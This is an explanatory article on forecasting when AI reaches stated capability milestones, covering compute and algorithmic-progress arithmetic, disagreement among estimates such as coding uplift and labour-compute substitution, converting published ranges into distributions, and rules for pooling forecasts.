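# Forecasting AI timelines from uncertain and conflicting parameter estimates

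## What an AI timeline model needs and why its inputs disagree

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated level of capability. Many forecasters choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional, while others choose something narrower, such as an AI that can take over all of a company's programming. Some forecasters rely on judgement alone, while others build a model. Most of the well-known models are based on the idea that AI becomes more capable as developers put more computation into training it. The forecaster estimates how much computation the chosen level will take and how fast the supply is growing, then works out when the supply will be large enough.

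The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins its history of AI timeline models with Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second and when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report of 2020 instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and its median forecast was about 2050. All such models need numbers that nobody can look up, and the published values for some of them differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

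### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps up to date, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all.

Developers also improve their methods, so reaching a given performance takes less compute each year. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which that compute falls annually. If this year's methods match last year's best model with a third of the compute, the factor is three.

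Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten used with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so a developer with better algorithms would need fewer.

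Because these numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Fivefold growth a year is about 0.7 OOM a year, because 10^0.7 is about 5. Forecasters can then add OOMs instead of multiplying growth factors. If compute grows fivefold (0.7 OOM) and algorithms improve by a factor of 3.2 (0.5 OOM), effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM, or about sixteenfold.

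The logarithmic scale also changes the midpoint between two estimates. Suppose one source puts a requirement at 10^24 FLOP and another at 10^30. The ordinary average is 5 × 10^29, which the smaller figure barely affects. The midpoint in OOM is 10^27, a thousand times more than the smaller figure and a thousand times less than the larger. When sources differ by factors, people usually mean the midpoint in OOM.

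### Distance divided by speed

The simplest timeline model has one line:

T = D / g

T is the number of years to the milestone. D is the gap, in OOM, between the effective compute of today's largest training run and what the milestone requires. The growth rate g, in OOM per year, is the sum of growth from compute and from algorithms.

If the gap D is 6 OOM, meaning that the milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, and growth g is 1.2 OOM a year, then T = 6 / 1.2 = 5 years. Dividing by g limits the effect of large disagreements about D. A source that puts the requirement a thousand times higher adds 3 OOM to the gap, but only 2.5 years to T at this growth rate. Much smaller disagreements about g can change T as much. Lowering g by 0.6 OOM a year, which halves it, doubles T to 10 years. Errors in g also have asymmetric effects, since raising g by the same amount shortens T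 by less than two years.

Davidson uses the same arithmetic in the first stage of his work, but he starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, rather than from the present. He asks how long it will take to get from there to AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. His best guess for that gap is 4 OOM and his average speed is 0.5 OOM a year, which gives eight years.

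### How far the sources differ

Davidson thinks that anything from about 1 to 8 OOM is plausible for his gap. The range is wide because it draws on largely unrelated lines of evidence. One is the experience of using OpenAI's early language models. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOM. Another is biology. Some data suggest that a brain 10% larger brings about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson admits that extrapolating this to a brain ten times larger is a big stretch, but it would give about 120 extra points, which he thinks would be enough. If a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the training compute, the gap is only 2 OOM. At his average speed, crossing the gap would take ten years by the first argument and four by the second.

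Estimates of the total requirement vary even more, from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP across the anchors in Cotra's report. The AI Futures Project no longer uses brain comparisons to estimate it. Instead, it extrapolates the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. This ties D to evidence from actual AI systems, but forecasters still have to guess which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

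Estimates of the growth rate, g, also differ, even though part of it is a matter of record. Davidson expected effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, to grow by about 0.7 OOM a year at first and then by about 0.4. Epoch AI's figure of 0.7 OOM a year covers training compute alone. Adding Davidson's own cautious assumption that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years brings g to about 0.8, and a doubling every year, the fast end of the measurements he cites, brings it to about 1.0. For a gap of 6 OOM, a g of 0.5 gives twelve years and a g of 1.0 gives six. The comparison is a little unfair to Davidson, who was describing a later period in which developers can no longer enlarge a training run by using a bigger share of the world's chips. Still, the AI Futures Project reports that both compute and algorithms have advanced faster than his model assumed, and that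 newer data move the model's median for AGI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Neither quantity can be observed directly, although both could be in chess, where programs and the human champion were rated on the same scale. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the champion in 1997. For machine intelligence in general, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no metric of progress. Benchmarks have multiplied since then, but nobody has yet trained a system that everyone accepts as having reached the milestone, so nobody knows how much effective compute it takes.

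The half of g that comes from algorithms is the hard half to estimate. The compute needed for a fixed performance is undefined until a task is specified, and methods that save much compute on one test may save little on another. Direct measures of capability have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four of them. Three show strong evidence that progress has sped up relative to a single linear trend from 2023, with models trained to reason at length improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several different curves fit each measure well, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

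### Deep uncertainty and measurement error

Averaging reduces ordinary measurement error. If several people weigh the same stone, their readings scatter around its true weight, and the average improves as readings accumulate. Estimating the past growth of training compute is fairly similar. Each training run used a definite number of operations, outsiders can estimate that number from hardware and training time, and better records would bring their estimates closer together.

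Davidson's estimates of 2 OOM and 5 OOM for his gap rest on different ideas of what makes a task hard for a machine. More precise data on brain size would therefore sharpen the first estimate without moving it towards the second. A forecaster has to decide which idea to believe, or how much to believe each.

Policy analysts call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, uses the term when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the alternative futures are or how actions lead to consequences. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016), in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, give a breakdown that suits forecasting models better, in which the parties may fail to agree on the system and its boundaries, on which outcomes matter and how much, or on the probabilities of the uncertain inputs.

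It is a matter of degree. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel place five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, and they quote the systems analyst Edward Quade, for whom random variation with known odds was "among the least of our worries" beside uncertainties with no known probabilities. AI timelines seem to sit well towards the ignorant end. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field, trace much of the disagreement to differing definitions of AGI, but they find that a good deal survives when the definition and the information are the same. People with similar training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Nor can a track record settle who is right, because the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. (Language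 models drafted most of the RAND text and the researchers checked it, so it is better as a guide to the debate than as independent evidence.)

### Parameters, structure and future paths

Uncertainty enters T = D / g in more than one place, and the remedies differ.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of a number already in the model. For example, Davidson gives a range of 1 to 8 OOM because he accepts that the gap has some size but does not know what it is. A probability distribution over D is a natural way to represent this uncertainty.

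Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model has the right parts, joined in the right way. Davidson's estimates changed substantially when he changed the structure but kept his best-guess gap at 4 OOM. The simple division gave eight years. A fuller model of human investment, which included bottlenecks that the simple version ignored, gave about twelve. When he also let AI automate part of the research and the wider economy, the estimate fell to about five. Putting ranges around D or g in the first version would not have revealed that it left out the automation of research. Davidson notes that even the full model assumes, among other things, that algorithmic progress only reduces the compute required and that data never runs short.

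In 2025, the AI Futures Project similarly pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, a change it attributes more to its modelling than to new evidence. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, then moved his personal median from late 2030, the date his parameters produced, to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out. This is an honest way to treat structural uncertainty, though the size of the allowance is a judgement that no calculation can check.

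A forecaster may know an input's current value well and still not know how it will change. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even a perfect measurement of the 2023 rate would have been a poor guide to 2025. There is also reason to doubt that training compute can keep growing at its present 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because the computing power of chips sold is growing by only 0.4. If both rates lasted, the largest training runs would have to use an ever larger share of the world's chips or take more and more time, and neither can continue without limit.

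The AI Futures Project expects that limits on chips, investment and energy could slow the growth of inputs, while AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress. A later post by the project confirms that the growth rate of effective compute changes over time in its full model. The formula still holds if g is the average growth rate over the whole period, but that average depends on when the rate changes. With a gap of 6 OOM, constant growth of 1.2 OOM a year takes five years to close it. If growth drops to 0.6 OOM a year after the first two years, closing the gap takes eight years, even though today's growth rate is the same in both cases.

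The borders between questions about parameters, path and structure are not sharp. Adding a parameter for the year in which growth slows turns a question about the path into a question about a parameter, and letting AI speed up research does the same to a question about structure. Each addition makes the model more complete but also adds a number that somebody has to guess. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

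### What pooling means

A forecaster with several estimates of D or g can choose one, run the model separately on each, or pool them into a single probability distribution. Pooling usually weights each source by how much the forecaster trusts it. Forecasters also pool finished forecasts this way. In its review of published timelines, Epoch AI took a weighted average of the probabilities from five models and obtained a median of 2089 for transformative or general AI. Two models had medians of 2052 and 2064, and the other three had medians beyond 2100. The pooled median therefore lies between 2064 and 2100, where no model has its median. Epoch AI warned that such results depend on the weights and even more on the method of averaging.

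A median of 2089 may be a sensible summary for someone who is unsure which model to believe, but it may also hide the most important fact, that the models fall into two distinct groups. The first question about any pooled range is when it fairly summarises what is known and when it averages over a disagreement that people ought to see. The second is whether pooling suits inputs that change over time. Ten careful estimates of last year's g, properly combined, give a good account of last year, but a timeline model needs g for future years.

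## Checking that the estimates measure the same thing

Before pooling several estimates, a forecaster has to find out why they differ. Two sources may use the same name for different quantities, or they may measure one quantity in different years or among different people. Averaging such figures is as meaningless as averaging a price in dollars with a price in yen. The forecaster can sometimes convert one figure into the terms of the other, but otherwise has to keep them separate. Pooling makes sense only when estimates of the same thing still differ, either because careful teams used different methods, each with its own errors, or because the evidence is too thin for anyone to know the answer.

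Most disagreements have several of these causes. The forecaster can rarely separate them using the numbers alone, and so has to go back to the original sources.

### How much AI speeds up programmers

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. The AI Futures Project uses it to help forecast the date of the Automated Coder, its milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists three pieces of evidence on the current uplift. A study by METR found 1.04x to 1.2x. A staff survey at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a geometric mean (an average on the logarithmic scale) of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour. Daniel Kokotajlo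 chose 2x for his own forecast. The figures are further apart than they look, since 1.04x is a gain of 4% and 4x is a gain of 300%.

The lowest figure comes from a randomised experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025. Fifty-seven experienced open-source developers listed more than 800 tasks they meant to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each took. Ten of them had taken part in an earlier METR study, and this group needed 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of 1/0.82, or 1.2x. The 47 new recruits needed 4% less time, a speed-up of 1.04x. So "1.04x to 1.2x" is a pair of point estimates for two groups, not an uncertainty range. METR's confidence intervals, converted in the same way, run from 0.92x to 1.6x for the returning developers and from 0.92x to 1.18x for the new ones, so neither result rules out that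 AI made no difference.

The experiment also had a selection problem. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they did not submit some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately leaned towards high values to explore the effect of selection and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, though no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

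Anthropic's 4x comes instead from a staff poll. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, the company asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes what appears to be the same poll, which 130 employees on research teams answered in March 2026. The median respondent reported about four times as much output. The question was about output in general, not coding speed, and staff had had the model for only a few weeks, since its first internal release on 24 February.

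METR and Anthropic measured different things in different groups of people, with AI systems several months apart. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and the experiment can't contribute much more than that to an estimate for 2026.

### Speed, value and changing tasks

Part of the remaining gap arises because "uplift" has more than one meaning. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, the ones people would do in a day without AI, from uplift on new tasks, the ones they choose once AI is available. Uplift in value is the increase in what their work is worth. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive an inequality that places uplift in value between the other two.

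Uplift estimates can be very misleading when they include tasks that people would not have done without AI. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as before for the rest of the week. The week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, a 3.9x speed-up, even if the website is worth almost nothing. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work done with Claude was on tasks that employees would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its staff saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with a coding agent, and METR treats those factors as a soft upper bound on true uplift.

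The same people give different estimates when asked about speed and about value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, the same ratio would turn their 4x into a value uplift of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. This conversion is crude because the respondents were different people and nobody checked their answers. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average.

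In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines his measure more explicitly, as how much faster everyone at a company would have to work, without AI, for the company to do equally well. His public guess is about 1.55x for all staff and 1.75x for research engineering alone. The engineering figure is lower than Anthropic's raw 4x by a factor of 2.3, but lower than the converted 1.9x to 2.7x by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5. The remaining gap is mostly the difference between a poll and one informed outsider's judgement, so a forecaster could reasonably pool the two estimates.

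### Conversions bring in new disagreements

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this would mean for research. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI has not sped up the rest of their work, a simple production model gives

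researcher uplift = (increase in code)^β

With β at one half, this is 8^0.5, or 2.8x. Research also needs compute, so Kwa applies Greenblatt's rough estimate that research speed grows as labour to the power of 0.55, which gives 1.8x. The figures 8x, 2.8x and 1.8x can therefore describe the same situation.

Kwa found that the 2.8x barely changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. It is more sensitive to β, which he holds fixed. It would be 1.9x if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3x if coding took 70%. AI-written code may also be longer than human code for the same function, or less useful. After allowing for such differences, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

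The step from researcher uplift to overall progress is even less certain. Greenblatt thinks that an uplift of about 5.3x would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, or about 40x. These conversions differ by a factor of more than seven, much more than the uplift estimates a forecaster might use with them differ from each other. A forecast that relies on such a conversion should include the uncertainty in the conversion factor.

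### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ, is exactly 1. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and enough extra labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and a shortage of compute eventually holds research back however much labour there is.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest they could readily swap one for the other. The equation is

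ln(K / H) = σ ln(w / r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI models, rather than just compute. As AI models grow, each of these experiments takes more compute, so its price can rise even while the price of a single operation falls. Accounting for this adds training compute to the equation and lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

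The choice of version reverses the paper's conclusion. Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI could improve its own algorithms at an explosive rate on fixed hardware. They consider this plausible if σ is above 1, but below 1 it would need a further condition that they find fairly implausible. Averaging the two estimates gives 1.24, which would suggest mild substitutes, but neither version supports that result. The average also mixes two quantities, because σ describes the trade-off between labour and compute in one version and between labour and large experiments in the other. A forecaster should keep the two estimates separate and say which version a forecast uses.

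Neither number is reliable in any case. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company can run never changed, and they warn that the estimate for experiments could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of that equation, which may help to explain the almost perfect fit. The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, which is generous because 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, though within the margin of error.

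Later citations leave out most of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to research labour, which is accurate but covers only half of their findings. "Compute" can also mean different things, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI systems and for training as separate bottlenecks. Estimates of the returns to research effort have a similar problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that they measure software quality by training efficiency, which may not be the right measure, and that they come from years when compute was also growing fast, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from added compute.

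### Turning a published range into a distribution

Once the remaining estimates refer to the same quantity, the forecaster has to convert each published range into a probability distribution. A range of "10 to 300" may be an 80% interval, with a 10% chance of a value beyond each end. It may also be a 90% interval or a pair of hard limits.

Epoch AI gives most inputs to its Direct Approach, a timeline model from 2023, as 80% intervals, but it gives the "slowdown factor" as a 70% interval. The model estimates how much training compute an AI would need before a human judge could no longer readily tell its scientific writing from an expert's. Measurements of how language models improve with scale indicate how much text an ideal judge would have to read to spot the difference. Human judges need more text, and the slowdown factor is how many times more. Its interval runs from 9.84 (the 15th percentile)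 to 290 (the 85th), with a median of 53.1.

Taking logarithms to base 10 turns these three numbers into 1.73, 0.99 and 2.46. The outer two are almost equally far from the median, so a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve, fits well. Its standard deviation in OOM is

s = (log upper limit − log lower limit) / 2z

where z is the number of standard deviations between the median and either limit. For a 70% interval z is 1.036, for 80% it is 1.282 and for 90% it is 1.645. The slowdown factor therefore has a standard deviation of 1.47 / 2.07, or about 0.71 OOM. Someone who mistook the limits for a 90% interval would get 0.45, and would put the 95th percentile at 290 instead of about 780. If the limits were hard, a lognormal would be the wrong shape, because it never quite reaches zero on either side. And if the median sat much closer to one limit than to the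 other, even on the logarithmic scale, the forecaster would need a skewed distribution.

The parameters stated in a report can also differ from those used in its simulation, so both need checking. Epoch AI's text gives the growth in spending on training runs as 146% to 246% a year, but the simulation settings in the appendix match 34% to 91%, an interval that Epoch AI had replaced in October 2023. The newer figures may also be in the wrong units. The same page puts past growth at 25.9% to 151.3% a year, so 146% and 246% look like growth factors of 1.46 and 2.46 written as percentage increases. Growth of 146% would multiply spending by 2.46 each year, or 0.39 OOM, while a factor of 1.46 is only 0.16 OOM.

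### Ranges that are too narrow

People tend to state ranges that are too narrow. When psychologists ask for 90% intervals on questions with known answers, usually far fewer than 90% of the intervals contain the answer. There is no obvious reason AI forecasters would be exempt, especially where they have little evidence. The slowdown factor, for example, came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input in the model.

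If two ranges don't overlap, the estimates may not measure the same thing. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared Epoch AI's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Epoch AI's 80% interval for yearly growth in spending on the largest training run was then 34% to 91%. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had a 90% range of 6.4% to 11%, entirely below Epoch AI's. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress into the model, its median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065.

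Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, because the two ranges describe slightly different things. The superforecasters' range is for average growth from 2024 to 2050, while Epoch AI's rate applies until spending nears a ceiling set by the size of the world economy. The superforecasters' range also runs from the median forecaster's 5th percentile to their 95th, so it shows how unsure a typical forecaster felt but not how much the forecasters disagreed.

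To widen a range, a forecaster can keep the median and increase the standard deviation. Suppose 70% intervals from polls like Epoch AI's contain the truth only half the time. The poll's limits of 9.84 and 290 then become the 25th and 75th percentiles, which lie 0.674 standard deviations from the median. The standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 1.09 orders of magnitude, and the 95th percentile rises from about 780 to about 3,300. Widening can also produce impossible values. About 6% of the new distribution lies below 1, which would mean that human judges outperform an ideal one, so the forecaster should cut the distribution off at 1 and rescale the rest.

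How much to widen an interval depends on how often the source's past intervals contained the true value, and AI forecasters have few resolved predictions to check. The widening factor will usually be a guess, so it is better to run the model with and without it. Widening also doesn't correct a bias. METR's confidence intervals account for chance variation but not for the developers who stayed away, and METR believes their absence lowered the estimated speedup. Widening the interval equally in both directions would give more weight to the possibility that AI slows programmers down, even though this bias suggests the true speedup is higher than the estimate.

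### A record for each estimate

A short record makes these problems easier to spot. It needs the quantity, its unit, the date when the data were collected (which may be well before publication), the setting, the method and any data shared with other sources. For coding uplift it might look like this:

| Source | Quantity and unit | Date | Setting | Method | Shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
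| METR | Time on submitted tasks without AI, divided by time with AI | From August 2025 | 57 open-source developers | Experiment, randomised by task | Ten developers from METR's earlier study |
| Anthropic | Output with Mythos Preview, divided by output with no AI | March 2026 | About 130 research staff | Self-report | Apparently one poll behind two Anthropic publications |
| Greenblatt, in Lifland and colleagues | Labour uplift across all AI research, as a factor | By August 2026 | Not specified | Personal judgement | Possibly Anthropic's poll, which he has discussed in public |

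Kokotajlo's 2x estimate has no row of its own, because he arrived at it by weighing the other three. Adding it to the pool would count the same evidence twice.

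## Combining several estimates into one distribution

When several sources have estimated the same quantity, the forecaster needs a rule for merging their distributions into one. Statisticians have proposed many rules, and they can produce very different results. For the three estimates below, the widest merged distribution has almost six times the spread of the narrowest. Each rule is based on an assumption about why the sources disagree, and it works well when that assumption is roughly true.

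In an invented example, three sources put the gap D at 3, 6 and 9 OOM, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 OOM. Each distribution has 90% of its probability within about 1.6 OOM of its central estimate. If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year, the three estimates put the milestone 2.5, 5 and 7.5 years away. The forecaster gives each source a weight of one third. Six common rules for combining the estimates all centre the result on 6 OOM, so they differ only in its spread and shape.

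### The linear pool

The linear pool is a weighted average of the sources' probability densities:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x)

Here p₁(x) is the first source's density at x, w₁ is that source's weight, and the weights add up to 1. To draw a value from the pool, the forecaster picks a source at random according to the weights and then draws from that source's distribution. This is the right procedure if one of the sources is correct and the forecaster can't tell which.

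The variance of the pool (the square of its standard deviation) is the average variance within the sources plus the variance of their centres. In the example this is 1 + 6 = 7, so the standard deviation is 2.65 OOM. The pool has three humps, at 3, 6 and 9. About 17% of the probability lies below 3, and nearly all of that comes from the first source, which has half of its probability there.

The usual problem with linear pools is that they are too wide when the sources are calibrated, meaning that their 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, and likewise for other ranges. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that this always happens when the calibrated sources differ. Their proof uses the fact that the truth is equally likely to fall at any percentile of a calibrated source's distribution. The truth's percentile in the pool is the weighted average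 of its percentiles in the sources, and this average varies less than the individual percentiles unless they are always equal. The truth therefore falls near the middle of the pool too often.

Earlier results covered special cases. Hora (2004) showed that mixing two different calibrated densities always gives an uncalibrated one, and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) found the same problem in linear pools of probabilities for yes-or-no events. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) measures the effect for a broad family of scoring rules and finds that, if the sources are calibrated, the pool's underconfidence is twice their expected disagreement. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out that seeking out diverse forecasters may therefore improve the central estimate but make the pooled distribution worse.

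Linear pools often do well in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan think this is partly because real sources tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and pooling widens them. AI forecasters' ranges are probably too narrow as well, but pooling corrects this unreliably, because the amount of widening depends on how much the sources disagree, not on how overconfident they are. If three overconfident sources happen to agree, the pooled range is as narrow as theirs.

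A forecaster with enough past data can correct the width of the combined distribution directly. The beta-transformed linear pool takes the linear pool's cumulative probability at each value, which is the probability that the quantity is no higher than that value, and applies the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Setting both parameters to 1 leaves the pool unchanged, while setting both to the same larger number narrows it around its median. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses this method for weather forecasts, with parameters estimated from training data. Almost no AI timeline forecasts have resolved, so anyone who used the method for them would have to guess α and β.

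### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities together after raising each to the power of its weight:

p(x) = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × p₃(x)^w₃

The constant c rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. If the sources are normal distributions, the pool is also normal, and its precision (1 divided by the variance) is the weighted average of the sources' precisions. All three sources in the example have a precision of 1, so the pool has a standard deviation of 1. The probability that D is below 3 is 0.13%, compared with 17% under the linear pool.

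The rule treats each source as having some evidence and averages the strength of that evidence across sources. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows this for a yes-or-no event when the forecasters share a prior, the probability they assigned before seeing any evidence. The pooled probability is then the one an expert with that prior would assign after seeing evidence of average strength. Adding another source with similar views doesn't make the pooled forecast more confident, which is reasonable if the sources have mostly read the same papers.

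Because the rule multiplies densities, the pool has zero density wherever any source does. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and counts it as an advantage over the linear pool, since each member of a group can block an outcome it finds unacceptable. When the goal is to estimate a fact, the veto effect is more often a danger. Suppose the third source gave hard limits of 7 and 11 OOM instead of a normal distribution. The pool would then exclude everything below 7, however little weight the forecaster gave that source, even though the first source puts almost all of its probability there.

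Normal distributions never reach zero, but something similar happens in the example. The pool's most likely value is 6 OOM, where the densities of the two outer sources are only about 1% of their own peaks. The rule also can't represent the disagreement as separate peaks. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a theorem that the logarithmic pool of log-concave densities, a class of single-peaked shapes that includes the normal, is always log-concave.

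The best-known argument for the logarithmic pool is external Bayesianity, which means that the forecaster gets the same result by updating each source on new evidence and then pooling them as by pooling first and then updating. Updating multiplies each source's density by the same likelihood L(x), the probability of the new evidence if x is the true value. Since the weights add up to 1, the powers of L(x) in the pool multiply to L(x). *Composite Bayesian inference* reports that no other rule has this property if the pooled density at x depends only on x and the sources' densities at x.

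It is less clear that the property is desirable. Suppose a new, independent measurement puts D at 8, with a standard deviation of 1. The third source had given values near 8 much more probability than the first had. Updating the linear pool changes the three sources' weights from a third each to about 0.2%, 32% and 68%, and moves the mean to 8.0. The logarithmic pool's mean moves only to 7.0, because its weights stay fixed however badly a source predicted the measurement. A forecaster who thinks one source is right and the others wrong would want the weights to change.

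### Averaging quantiles

Published forecasts usually give a few percentiles, such as a median and a 90% range, and the simplest way to combine them is to average them one by one. If Q₁(u) is the value at percentile u in the first source's distribution, the rule is

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + w₃Q₃(u)

In the example, the sources' 5th percentiles are 1.4, 4.4 and 7.4, which average 4.4. Their 95th percentiles are 4.6, 7.6 and 10.6, which average 7.6. The result is a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, the same as the logarithmic pool.

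The two rules give different results when some sources give narrower distributions than others. For example, one source might have a centre of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and another a centre of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. With equal weights, quantile averaging gives a centre of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The logarithmic pool favours the narrower distribution and gives a centre of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Quantile averaging is therefore safer if a narrow range may only reflect overconfidence.

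Quantile averaging assumes that each source's distribution has roughly the right width but sits too high or too low, and that these errors tend to cancel. If the sources all have the same shape and width, the result has that width too, no matter how far apart their centres are. For example, three such sources centred on 3, 6 and 9 give the same result as three all centred on 6.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, show that quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool but a smaller variance. In their tests on growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging did better both where the linear pool was too wide and where it was too narrow. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* shows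 theoretically that, with calibrated sources, the quantile average is still underconfident but less so than the linear pool.

In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) found the opposite problem in data from 49 studies of expert judgement. Quantile averaging gave the most informative distributions of the methods he compared, but their statistical accuracy was poor. In 28 of the studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate. Economic forecasters see the outcome soon and can learn from mistakes, whereas AI forecasters may wait decades. Cooke's results are therefore probably the better guide to AI timelines, and they suggest that quantile averages of timeline forecasts will be too narrow.

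A related method takes the median of the sources' cumulative probabilities at each value. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, this median is better calibrated than the average of the probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. It also limits the influence of an extreme source. But in the example it returns the middle source's distribution, and would do so even if the outer two were at −20 and 30.

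### Multiplying independent evidence

If the sources measured the same value and made independent errors, the forecaster should multiply their densities without shrinking them first:

p(x) = c × p₁(x) × p₂(x) × p₃(x)

This treats the sources like repeated weighings of the stone in the first section. With normal distributions, the precisions add. Three sources with a precision of 1 each give a total of 3, so the standard deviation is 1/√3, or 0.58 OOM. The probability that D is below 3 falls to about one in ten million.

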